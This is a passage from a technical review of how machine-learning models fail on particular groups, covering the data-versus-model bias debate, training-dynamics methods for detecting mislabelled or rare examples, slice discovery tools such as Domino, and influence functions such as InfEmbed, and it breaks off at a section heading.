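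Simulations supported this account. When 90% of the examples fitted the shortcut, the best small model had a 28.5% error on the worst group, while large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were balanced, large models did better than every small one. The harm from using a large model also disappeared when the shortcut feature contained no information. On real images, a large model trained on a balanced subset with less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

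In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) conclude that the gaps between groups in large vision models are mostly due to variance. They treat noise as zero because most image datasets record only one label per image, and bias as zero because the models have low training error. By Chen's definitions, however, a model with no training errors can still be biased. If large networks typically misclassify 60% of the smallest CelebA group and the labels are correct, the networks' majority vote must be wrong on at least a fifth of that group. On the other four fifths, fewer than half the networks can be wrong about each image, so those images contribute at most 40 of the 60 points of error.

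Penalising unequal errors between groups during training can harm the worst-off group. A large network already gets nearly every training example right, so the penalty has almost nothing to correct. In experiments on CelebA, stronger penalties narrowed the gap between groups on the test set but also lowered accuracy for the worst-off group. Developers who look only at the gap would mistake this for an improvement.

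Pruning reduces a network's capacity after training by removing parts of it so that it needs less computation to run. Bell and Sagun mention earlier work that identified examples that networks often stop predicting correctly after compression. Comparing each group's errors before and after pruning would show whether those examples are concentrated in one group.

### Is bias a data problem?

In June 2020, a program for sharpening blurred faces turned a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) recounts the argument that followed on Twitter between Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. LeCun wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". The program had been trained mainly on pictures of white people, and LeCun predicted that the same program trained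 on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African.

The best argument for this view is that changing the data while keeping the program the same moves the errors to another group. The book reviews fit that pattern, as do the simulations in which balanced groups made large models harmless. Changing the architecture cannot supply information about faces that is missing from the training data. Better data can also benefit every later model, while a carefully tuned penalty may suit only one.

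Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, argues that a model doesn't merely reflect bias in its data and that changing its design can be less burdensome than comprehensive data collection. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, Hooker argues against relying on data repairs because they require developers to know in advance which attributes matter and to have complete, reliable labels for them, which they rarely do. Hooker also notes that choices such as training length and the use of privacy techniques can affect accuracy for underrepresented groups. The results with fixed data from Bell and Sagun and from Ginjala and colleagues support this view.

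Stinson gives an example in which changing the data would be absurd. School boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, and a shortage of teachers delayed the last classes by two weeks. Most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names was accurate, and the harm came from using alphabetical order to distribute something scarce. The rule wasn't a trained classifier, so the example shows only that a rule can cause unfairness, not how often learning algorithms do.

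Part of the dispute is about blame. Stinson distinguishes where a bias lies from who is responsible for it. A defect in a dataset doesn't show whether the people who collected it were careless, and a well-meaning developer can still choose a model that fails on one group.

### Causes that need both data and model

The two sides are often describing different experiments on the same system. One changes the data and keeps the algorithm, while the other does the reverse, and both can change a group's error rate. Suppose the error rates for a small group follow the pattern in the simulations by Sagawa and colleagues:

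| | Unbalanced data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 28% | 20% |
| Large model | 55% | 15% |

A large model trained on unbalanced data has an error of 55%. Balancing the data would cut that error by 40 points, and switching to a small model instead would cut it by 27. These reductions add up to 67 points, more than the total error, so they can't be separate shares of it. The failure depends on the combination of a large model and unbalanced data, since balancing the data would cut the small model's error by only 8 points.

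An imbalance in the data need not harm a particular model, as Alloula and colleagues found for women in chest X-rays.

A successful data repair also doesn't prove that the data were defective. In the FairFace experiment, every racial category started with the same number of images. Bell and Sagun added more faces labelled Black, until that category was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others, and the accuracy gap narrowed. Showing the model the group's existing images twice as often also helped, though less. The extra images compensated for the model's difficulty with the group, even though the group had started with as many images as the others.

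## Telling mislabelled, rare and corrupted examples apart during training

Retraining a model with different data or a different design shows how a group's errors respond, but it takes a lot of compute. Several methods use evidence from a single training run to guess why an example is difficult. They track the example's training dynamics, which are the changes in the model's loss or prediction on that example during training.

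### One score for four kinds of difficulty

The cross-entropy loss on an example depends only on the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If that probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and any of these images could have it:

- a clear image with a wrong label
- a correctly labelled image of a rare subtype
- a complex image, which takes a more complicated rule than most
- an image too degraded to show the answer

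Learning time doesn't separate them either. Networks usually fit common, simple patterns first, so all four kinds tend to come late.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* measured the mix of mislabelled and hard images in ImageNet's validation set, where people had relabelled every image and judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and 11% had a correct label and showed a single object. Failure by all 66 classifiers is therefore a strong sign of a wrong label, but deleting these images would also remove about 700 with correct labels.

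### Learning one half, then forgetting it

Maini, Garg and colleagues, in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, add a second measurement:

1. Split the training set at random into halves A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it gives every example its recorded label. An example's learning time is the epoch after which the network always gets it right.
3. Continue training on B alone. The forgetting time of an example in A is the epoch after which the network never again predicts its recorded label.

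Suppose half A contains a dog labelled "cat". Half B contains many similar dogs with correct labels, and training on them soon changes the network's prediction for the mislabelled one. A correctly labelled picture of a rare animal has nothing similar in B, so the network's prediction for it changes slowly. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model, assuming that B contains no rare or mislabelled examples. After unlimited training the model forgets both the rare and the mislabelled examples in A, but at an intermediate stage it has forgotten only the mislabelled ones.

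The test of rarity used photographs in 20 classes, each made up of five subclasses with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Learning time depended strongly on subclass size, but forgetting time hardly did. The test of complexity used handwritten digits and the harder-to-classify photographs of CIFAR-10, with 10% of each mislabelled. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled ones, but forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner.

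The next table gives each score's AUC for ranking mislabelled images above correctly labelled ones. "Accuracy while learning" is how often the network classified an image correctly while training on half A.

| Dataset | Learning time | Accuracy while learning | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
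| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Maini and colleagues write that forgetting time outperforms the alternatives on every dataset, but one alternative, accuracy during learning, does better on CIFAR-100. The advantage of forgetting time is clearer when developers delete the suspected examples. Deleting late-learned images from CIFAR-10 hurt test accuracy more than deleting random ones, which suggests that many were rare but useful. Deleting quickly forgotten images improved accuracy when some labels were wrong.

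A network can also quickly forget correctly labelled examples. The team's network for telling horses from aeroplanes, for example, soon forgot planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The other half of the data presumably contained many horses on grass, which taught the network to associate green with horses. Forgetting time therefore detects conflict with the majority pattern, which can come from a wrong label or from a rare combination such as a waterbird on land.

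The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. A large network learns B without forgetting A if the rate is very low, but may forget everything if it is very high. At ordinary rates, forgetting times were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between random seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning times.

### Matching loss curves to known examples

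*Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) introduced MAP-D, a method that compares each example with others whose defects the developer has created. The developer builds probe sets of 250 examples each, adds them to the training data, and records every example's loss after each epoch. MAP-D then finds the 20 probe examples whose loss curves are closest to an unknown example's curve. If 14 of them come from the wrong-label probe set, MAP-D estimates a 70% probability that the unknown example's label is wrong.

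Most probes need no human annotation. Randomly relabelling images produces the mislabelled probes, and adding Gaussian noise produces the corrupted ones. Typical and atypical images are selected using published scores of how often networks classify an image correctly without having trained on it. On held-out probe examples from ImageNet, MAP-D identified the type correctly about 82% of the time with the four most separable types and 78% with all six, compared with 25% and 17% for random guessing.

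Those figures show that artificial defects produce different loss curves. The method works on a real dataset only if natural defects produce similar curves to the artificial ones and each probe contains only the kind of example it is meant to represent. The atypical probe may also contain mislabelled images, because a network that hasn't trained on a mislabelled image will usually predict a label other than the one given, which gives the image a low score too. ImageNet images that matched the wrong-label probe included real labelling errors, but also pictures with several objects and pictures in which the labelled object was barely visible.

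MAP-D can also find examples from a particular group. On Waterbirds and the CelebA faces, Siddiqui and colleagues used validation images with group labels as probes. MAP-D found members of the small groups at least as well as JTT, which treats the examples an early model gets wrong as members of those groups.

### Adding variants of difficult examples

D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, train the network on randomly flipped and cropped versions of the images, a technique called data augmentation. Extra views of a rare but correctly labelled animal should help the network learn it, whereas extra views of a horse labelled "donkey" all repeat the wrong label.

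The training sets were versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 60% typical, 20% atypical and 20% randomly relabelled images. All images were augmented for the first three epochs. After that, only the 20% whose recorded labels had the lowest probability were augmented, and these were chosen again at every epoch.

Without augmentation, the atypical and mislabelled images had similarly low probabilities, and by the end of training the ranking couldn't separate them. Augmenting all the images raised the atypical ones in the ranking, but towards the end the network began to memorise the wrong labels and the two kinds overlapped again. Targeted augmentation kept the two kinds separate throughout training.

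D'souza and colleagues show this in plots and don't report how many images a cut-off would misclassify. Under one of their definitions, "atypical" images appeared once in training and typical ones twice, which is a much milder imbalance than a disease with twelve cases would create. The experiment also didn't include degraded images, and flipping or cropping an unreadable X-ray adds no information about the patient.

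### Low confidence or real uncertainty

Seedat, Crabbé and colleagues, in *Data-IQ*, work with tables of medical records, where patients with similar recorded features can have different outcomes. They save the model at $E$ points during training and calculate two averages for each patient:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \qquad\qquad v = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(1-p_e)$$

Here $p_e$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded outcome at point $e$. The average $\bar{p}$ is the model's confidence in that outcome, and $v$ is the data uncertainty, which is highest when the model gives the outcomes similar probabilities.

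| Probability of the recorded outcome | Confidence | Data uncertainty | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 throughout | 0.95 | 0.05 | Easy |
| 0.05 throughout | 0.05 | 0.05 | Hard |
| 0.50 throughout | 0.50 | 0.25 | Ambiguous |

An example is easy if its confidence is high and its data uncertainty is below the median, and hard if both are low. All others are ambiguous. In Data Maps, an earlier method, ambiguous examples are those whose probabilities fluctuate during training, so the patient in the last row would not have counted as ambiguous.

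The categories suggest different fixes. An ambiguous patient may need another test because the recorded features don't determine the outcome, while a hard patient may have a wrong label. But a hard patient may also have an accurate record and have survived unexpectedly. A model's predicted probability may also stay near 0.50 because the model is too simple or has seen too few similar patients.

The two averages are also partly redundant. Data uncertainty equals $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$ minus the variance of the probabilities over training, so if the predictions barely change, data uncertainty adds almost no information beyond average confidence.

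### Counting wrong labels from held-out predictions

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) combines earlier ideas into a method that doesn't need training dynamics. Confident learning estimates how many examples have each combination of recorded and true label, using predictions for each example from models that weren't trained on it. A developer can get these predictions by cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others.

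Each class $j$ has its own threshold, the average probability of $j$ among examples labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

If an example's predicted probability for class $j$ reaches the threshold $t_j$, the method treats $j$ as the example's true class. If several classes reach their thresholds, it chooses the most probable of them, and if none does, it doesn't count the example.

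If the thresholds are 0.70 for "sick" and 0.90 for "healthy", an image labelled healthy with a 0.75 probability of disease counts as sick but mislabelled. One with a probability of 0.60 counts as neither sick nor healthy, even though the model gives disease the higher probability. If 540 of 1,000 images labelled healthy count as healthy and 60 as sick, scaling these counts up to all 1,000 images gives an estimate of 100 wrong labels.

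Setting a separate threshold for each class protects rare classes, on which models tend to be less confident. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes an example with unbalanced classes in which a detector without this protection, using raw confidence, treated every member of the smaller class as suspect. After recalibration, it flagged examples from both classes.

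The thresholds don't adjust for groups, because the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sick patients come from one clinic, where annotators recorded 30 of them as healthy. A model that recognises the clinic's images gives its sick patients a 0.70 probability of the label "sick" and all other sick patients 0.98. The threshold for "sick" is then about 0.96, and the method counts none of the 30 errors. If the developer runs the count on the clinic alone, the threshold drops to 0.70 and the method counts all 30.

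### Tests across kinds of difficulty

Most of these methods were first tested on randomly flipped labels. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) introduced the benchmark H-CAT to compare 13 methods on eight kinds of difficulty, with more than 14,000 combinations of method, data, model and settings. The comparison included Data-IQ and confident learning, but not second-split forgetting, because it requires further training on other data.

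Labels flipped uniformly at random were easy to find, as were images from an unrelated dataset. Plausible mistakes, such as a car labelled "truck", were harder, and so were correctly labelled images with unusual framing. Methods that track the model's confidence during training did best overall. Closely related methods, such as Data-IQ and Data Maps, didn't differ significantly. Every method got worse as the share of difficult examples grew.

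The main tests introduced one kind of difficulty at a time and measured how well each method separated those examples from ordinary ones. A method that gives low scores to both mislabelled and rare examples passes both tests but can't tell the two apart. Seedat and colleagues say that H-CAT can't show which kind of difficulty a dataset contains. In an extra experiment, they combined visual changes with plausible wrong labels. The methods that had worked on each problem alone still found the difficult images, but finding them doesn't show which defect caused the difficulty.

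A newer comparison, *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), tests only whether a method can detect wrong labels. The MAP-D test, in which the method scored 78% at telling six types of examples apart, is closer to what a developer needs when a model fails on a group.

### What false alarms cost

Kumar's work on Waterbirds, which blurred the training images to see which predictions changed, also provides a detector for images with scarce combinations of bird and background. It flagged 169 of the 240 such images, a recall of 70.4%. It also flagged 293 images with common combinations, so only 36.6% of its flags were correct (its precision).

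The false alarms did little harm, because Kumar used the flags only to give images more weight. Balancing the training data with the flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups. The result might be worse with noisy labels, because networks also memorise mislabelled images individually. The blur test would probably flag those images too, and rebalancing would then give wrong labels more weight.

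False alarms matter more when developers delete the flagged images. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, randomly changed between 5% and 40% of the labels in several image datasets. One version of their method measures how often similar images have a different label and how far each image lies from the nearest cluster of images. A statistical model then divides the dataset into a clean part and a noisy part. Their precision and recall on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, imply these numbers per 1,000 images for a ResNet-50 network:

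| Wrong labels | Wrong labels found | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 195 | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 183 | 35% |
| 200 | 199 | 116 | 63% |
| 400 | 392 | 17 | 96% |

Precision usually drops when wrong labels are rare, but here the share of correct labels that the method flags also rises, from 3% in the last row to 21% in the first. The method always divides the images into two parts, so when few labels are wrong, difficult images with correct labels fill up the noisy part. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this. In several settings with little noise, the cleaning lowered test accuracy. An implementation of confident learning did somewhat better in the first row, flagging about 122 correct labels, but it missed 8 of the 50 wrong ones.

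Some of the 195 false alarms may be real label errors, because ImageNet had wrong labels before the experiment. If 5% of the other 950 labels were wrong, they would account for at most 48 of the false alarms.

### From flagged examples to a verdict on a group

An error slice that consists of a rare subtype will attract many false alarms even if all its labels are correct. To judge what is wrong with the group, a developer has to correct the number of flags for the detector's mistakes. Let $h$ be the share of wanted examples that the detector flags, $f$ the share of other examples that it flags, and $r$ the share of the slice that it flags. The true share $s$ of wanted examples satisfies $r = sh + (1-s)f$, so

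$$s = \frac{r - f}{h - f}$$

For Kumar's detector, $h$ is 0.704 and $f$ is 0.064. If it flagged 80 of the 200 training images in a slice, the estimated share of scarce combinations would be $(0.40 - 0.064)/0.64$, about 53%, or 105 images. Multiplying the 80 flags by the precision of 36.6% would give only 29. That precision comes from a dataset where scarce combinations make up 5% of the images, so it doesn't apply to a slice where they are much more common.

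With several types, each has its own equation. Suppose tests on probe sets show that a detector sorts examples like this:

| True type | Called ordinary | Called rare | Called mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Rare | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Mislabelled | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The detector calls 22.5% of the slice mislabelled. If the true shares are $o$, $r$ and $m$, then $0.05o + 0.30r + 0.80m = 0.225$. Solving this together with the equations for the other two types gives the corrected shares:

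| Type | Detector's share, slice | Detector's share, other data | Corrected, slice | Corrected, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 82.0% | 50% | 90% |
| Rare | 24.5% | 8.0% | 40% | 5% |
| Mislabelled | 22.5% | 10.0% | 10% | 5% |

After correction, the share of rare examples is 35 points higher in the slice than elsewhere, while the share of mislabelled examples is only 5 points higher. Collecting more data therefore looks more promising than relabelling, although the raw shares make the two problems look similar in size.

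The correction is sensitive to errors in the first table. With 250 probe examples, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the detector actually classifies 36% of rare examples as mislabelled and 44% as rare, the estimated share of wrong labels in the slice falls from 10% to 3%.

A larger risk is that the detector performs differently inside the slice. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, two AI judges inspected images and their labels, and found 68% of the wrong labels on difficult ImageNet images. The study used the judges' error rates on ImageNet to correct their count for ImageNet-A, another set of difficult photographs, and estimated that at most 3% of its labels were wrong. A human annotator found 14 wrong labels and put the share at 10%. The judges had found only one of the 14.

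It is safer to check a sample of labels from the slice itself, which requires no error rates from elsewhere. If a detector flags 130 of the slice's 500 images, experts could review 50 flagged and 50 unflagged images chosen at random. If they find 30 wrong labels among the flagged images and 1 among the unflagged, the estimate for the slice is $0.60 \times 130 + 0.02 \times 370$, or about 85 wrong labels.

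When no expert is available, comparing groups can at least show where to look for labelling errors. Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning to object outlines and compared the amount and direction of suspected errors between groups. The direction can reveal whether annotators drew one group's outlines too small or too large. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) look for unequal labelling errors by estimating each training example's effect on the model (*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*).

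### Where the signals fail

All of these methods look for examples that are inconsistent with the rest of the data, so they can miss systematic errors. If annotators always record one subtype of a disease as healthy, the network learns that rule early. Training on the second half of the data reinforces it, because that half contains the same errors, and held-out predictions match the wrong labels with high confidence. If annotators get only 60% of the subtype wrong, the correctly labelled 40% are the exceptions, and a detector may flag them instead of the errors.

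Wrong labels within a rare group are also hard to identify. A network quickly forgets a dog's wrong label because the other half of the data contains plenty of correctly labelled dogs. If a subtype has only two cases, the other half may contain nothing similar to correct the prediction, so a mislabelled case could look like any other rare one. The main experiments hardly test this, because Maini and colleagues mislabelled only examples from common groups in their synthetic data, and D'souza and colleagues relabelled only images they hadn't already classed as atypical.

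Corrupted inputs can hide wrong labels too. In the benchmark by Islam and colleagues, corruption makes a picture of a dog look more and more like a black cat, so the wrong label "cat" fits the corrupted image and may not stand out.

Pretraining changes how to interpret these signals. A pretrained network may learn a subtype immediately because it has seen thousands of similar images elsewhere, even if the hospital's own data contain only three. Early learning then reflects the pretraining data, not good coverage in the hospital's dataset. Forgetting can still help identify wrong labels. Maini and colleagues list ten sentences from film reviews that a pretrained language model forgot within three epochs, and all ten were mislabelled.

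Pretraining can also make a detector look better than it is. Fang and colleagues used pretrained networks, and such networks are often trained on ImageNet. If theirs were, they would already have seen many of the ImageNet-100 photographs with their original labels. Planted errors would then stand out, while errors in the original labels would look normal because the networks had learned them during pretraining. Recall on planted errors would therefore overstate how many of the original errors the method can find.

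## Grouping errors by cause and tracing them to training examples

Training dynamics show which training examples are difficult, but they don't connect those examples to a particular failure. Slice discovery searches a model's test errors for recognisable groups. Influence functions then estimate which training examples raised or lowered the loss on such a group.

### Finding groups of errors automatically

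Developers often don't know in advance which groups to check, and a dataset may not record attributes such as chest drains. Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, searches for failing groups in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A pretrained network turns each test case into a list of numbers, its embedding. For photographs, the team used CLIP, which places images and fitting descriptions close together.
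2. **Cluster.** A statistical model sorts the cases into clusters by their embeddings, recorded labels and predictions.
3. **Describe.** Domino takes a cluster's average embedding, subtracts the average for its most common class, and picks the closest of several thousand phrases.

The clustering step chooses clusters $S_j$ that make the following quantity as large as possible over all cases:

$$\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(u \mid S_j)\,\big[P(y \mid S_j)\,P(\hat{y} \mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

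where $u$ is a case's embedding, $y$ its recorded label and $\hat{y}$ the model's prediction. With $\gamma = 0$ only content matters. A larger $\gamma$ favours clusters whose members share the same kind of error, such as sick patients whom the model calls healthy.

Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the 1,235 benchmark settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On rare and noisy-label slices in natural images, its clustering was about twice as precise as the next-best method. On correlation slices, simply sorting the cases by recorded label and prediction worked better. The descriptions were right less than half of the time:

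| Natural images | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice's name (or a synonym) ranked first | 34.7% | 41.0% | 39.0% |
| Ranked in the top ten | 57.4% | 55.4% | 48.7% |

The team also tried using the failing classifier's internal representations as embeddings. This lowered precision by nearly 15 points on natural images, but by much less for correlation slices. A classifier that relies on a chest drain has to represent the drain, but one that never learned a rare subclass may have no distinct representation of it.

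Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, because a model may fail on slices that the tools miss.

### Newer methods

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the wrong predictions and clusters the misclassified cases by them. The next table compares it with Domino on the same models. Precision is the share of true members among the ten cases that fit a cluster best, and purity is the share of true members in the whole cluster.

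| Dataset | Domino, precision | CB-SLICE, precision | Domino, purity | CB-SLICE, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Some of CB-SLICE's advantage over Domino comes from clustering only the errors, as Konforti and colleagues acknowledge. Domino also has to sort all the correctly classified cases, which lowers the purity of its clusters. CB-SLICE needs a complete and accurate list of concepts, which many datasets lack.

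For chest X-rays, Liu and colleagues extended Domino's clustering to radiologists' reports and metadata, such as view direction. They repeatedly trained classifiers with a planted defect and measured precision.

| Information used | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
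| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All errors, without clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The rare group consisted of side views, and the metadata include the view, which makes the score of 0.91 less impressive. Noisy labels were the hardest case. Only three of the seven combinations of information tested did better than treating all the errors as one group, and with metadata alone more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. The test sets had only 300 images, 20% of them from the failing group, and precision improved when that share rose to 30%.

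### A description is not an explanation

In the noisy-label experiment, the word that best distinguished the failing X-rays was "portable". It fit because portable machines usually take frontal views, and the team had flipped labels on frontal views. But a developer who didn't know about the flipped labels might have blamed the image quality of portable machines and bought new ones. The word would also fit if the failures came from a shortage of frontal views in the training data.

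In some of the slices CB-SLICE finds, the model predicts all the important concepts correctly but still gets the class wrong. Konforti and colleagues attribute this to combinations that are rare in the training data. For example, men with blond hair and without a big nose made up at most about 1.5% of the male faces, while women with the same features made up about 22% of the female faces. In another slice, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds because it wrongly predicted "medium size", a concept that appeared with waterbirds about 94% of the time. The background alone didn't explain these errors, since the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly.

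If a model predicts the concepts correctly but is marked wrong on the class, the combination of concepts isn't necessarily rare. The test label may be wrong, in which case the model is marked wrong even if it predicted the true class.

### The influence of one training example

To look for causes in the training data, one could remove a training example, retrain the model and see how its loss on the failing cases changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that doing this for every example is usually computationally infeasible. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate the result without retraining:

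$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z'; \theta)^\top H_\theta^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z; \theta)$$

- $\nabla_\theta L(z'; \theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example $z'$. It shows how the loss changes as each parameter changes, and so which way the example pulls the parameters.
- $H_\theta$, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because one example can move the parameters further there.
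- $\nabla_\theta L(z; \theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the test case $z$. It converts a shift in the parameters into a change in the test loss.

Dividing $I$ by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in test loss if $z'$ were removed. A negative value means the test loss would fall, so $z'$ harms that prediction.

Suppose a model has one parameter, predicts that parameter's value for every case, and has a loss of half the squared error. Trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, it predicts their mean, 4. On a test case with the value 2, its loss is 2. The gradient is $4 - 2 = 2$ on the test case and $4 - 10 = -6$ on the training value 10, and the curvature is 1, so $I = -12$. The estimated change in test loss from removing the 10 is $-12/4 = -3$. Retraining without the 10 gives a prediction of 2 and a loss of zero, so the true change is $-2$. The formula ranks all four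 training values correctly by influence but gets the size of the effect wrong.

### How InfEmbed groups errors

Wang and colleagues, who require the errors in a slice to be wrong for the same reason, use influence to define what that means. Their method, InfEmbed, works as follows:

1. For each test case, consider the list of its influences from every training example. Two errors have the same root cause if their lists are similar.
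2. These lists are as long as the training set, so replace each with a short vector $\mu(z)$, usually of 100 numbers. An approximation of the inverse Hessian, $H_\theta^{-1} \approx M\lambda^{-1}M^\top$, gives $\mu(z) = \lambda^{-1/2} M^\top \nabla_\theta L(z; \theta)$. The dot product $\mu(z')^\top\mu(z)$ is then the estimated influence of $z'$ on $z$.
3. Cluster the test cases by their short vectors. The team proves that cases with similar vectors also have similar lists of influences.
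4. Add up the vectors in a failing cluster and find the training examples whose dot product with the sum is most negative. These are the cluster's opponents, the examples estimated to raise its loss the most.

InfEmbed was more precise than Domino in every part of the 1,235-setting benchmark except noisy labels in brain-wave recordings:

| Data | Method | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
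| Natural images | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Natural images | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Medical images | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Medical images | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Brain-wave recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Brain-wave recordings | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

On SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial pictures, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the method PlaneSpot. But its false discovery rate was higher, at 15% against 7%.

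The definition of a root cause can fail to separate model errors from labelling errors, because once the model is fixed, a test case's influences depend only on its input and recorded label. Suppose the model predicts "cat" for two similar photographs labelled "dog", one of an unusual dog and the other of a cat that an annotator mislabelled. InfEmbed will probably put them in the same cluster, although the model is wrong only about the dog.

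### What the opponents looked like

Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to a network with 69% accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet test images. They found 25 slices, totalling 954 images, on which accuracy was 34.9%. One slice consisted mostly of sidewinder snakes, which the network often classified as horned vipers. Its strongest opponents were training images of horned vipers. Another slice contained vine snakes and analogue clocks, and its opponents all showed a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake.

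Opponents aren't necessarily faulty examples. If the viper images are correctly labelled, deleting them might reduce the errors on sidewinders but would probably make the network worse at recognising vipers.

In the second case study, a language model sorted 7,600 news items into four categories and misclassified 475. Its accuracy was 3% on the 452 items in nine slices, which contained about 92% of the errors. One slice had 139 items, nearly all labelled "science/technology" but classified as "business". They included a report on Intel's profits, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong. The 3% accuracy overstates the failure, because InfEmbed uses the recorded labels and can separate errors from similar items that the model got right.

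For a more controlled test, the team planted a shortcut in hand X-rays used to estimate bone age. They added a tag, a stripe or blur to every training image from one of five age groups and left the test images unchanged. In all three versions, the worst slice contained test images from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the added mark. The network had learned from those images to rely on the mark. Even in this test, a person has to inspect the opponents to work out which feature they share. InfEmbed also can't find kinds of error that don't appear in the test data.

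### Patterns that data defects might leave

The evidence that each defect leaves its own pattern of influence is uneven. If each one does, a developer could use the pattern to choose a repair.

| Defect | Pattern to expect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The opponents resemble the slice but have different labels | Partly tested, with randomly flipped labels |
| Spurious correlation | The opponents share a feature unrelated to the task | Tested with planted marks in X-rays |
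| Too few examples | Only a few training examples help the slice | Inferred |
| Low-quality inputs | Many training examples each have a little influence | Inferred |

Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the training labels at random and ranked each training example by its influence on its own loss. Checking the highest-ranked examples first found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss. This shows that influence can help find scattered label errors, but not that it can identify label noise as the cause of a group's failure. That is harder because opponents that look similar but have a different label can be correctly labelled, as the sidewinders' opponents were, since horned vipers really are a different snake. If only the test labels are wrong, the opponents may also be correctly labelled examples of the true class. An expert therefore has to check the labels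 of both the test examples and their opponents.

Feldman and Zhang found that most of the test images in their high-influence pairs depended strongly on a single training image, which fits the pattern for scarcity. But those test images were not a failing group, and a slice may have few helpful training examples because the network hasn't learned to use the relevant ones it was given.

Diffuse influence is the least certain pattern. Blurred test images may be influenced mostly by blurred training images, which would make the influence concentrated. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) also point out that a total near zero can come from many weak effects or from strong effects that cancel out, so they propose measuring the spread of the individual influences as well as their sum. When they split random groups of handwritten digits into two clusters, the clusters often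 had quite different effects on the ten classes, and in one example had opposite effects on several classes.

Work on separating the causes is recent. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) compares ways of finding mislabelled and anomalous training examples, and treats a system that could identify and repair any mixture of defects as a goal for future research. *DeMix* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses vectors of influences to debug training data with a mixture of defects that includes label errors, faulty features and spurious correlations, but not scarcity.

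### Blaming scarcity by counting

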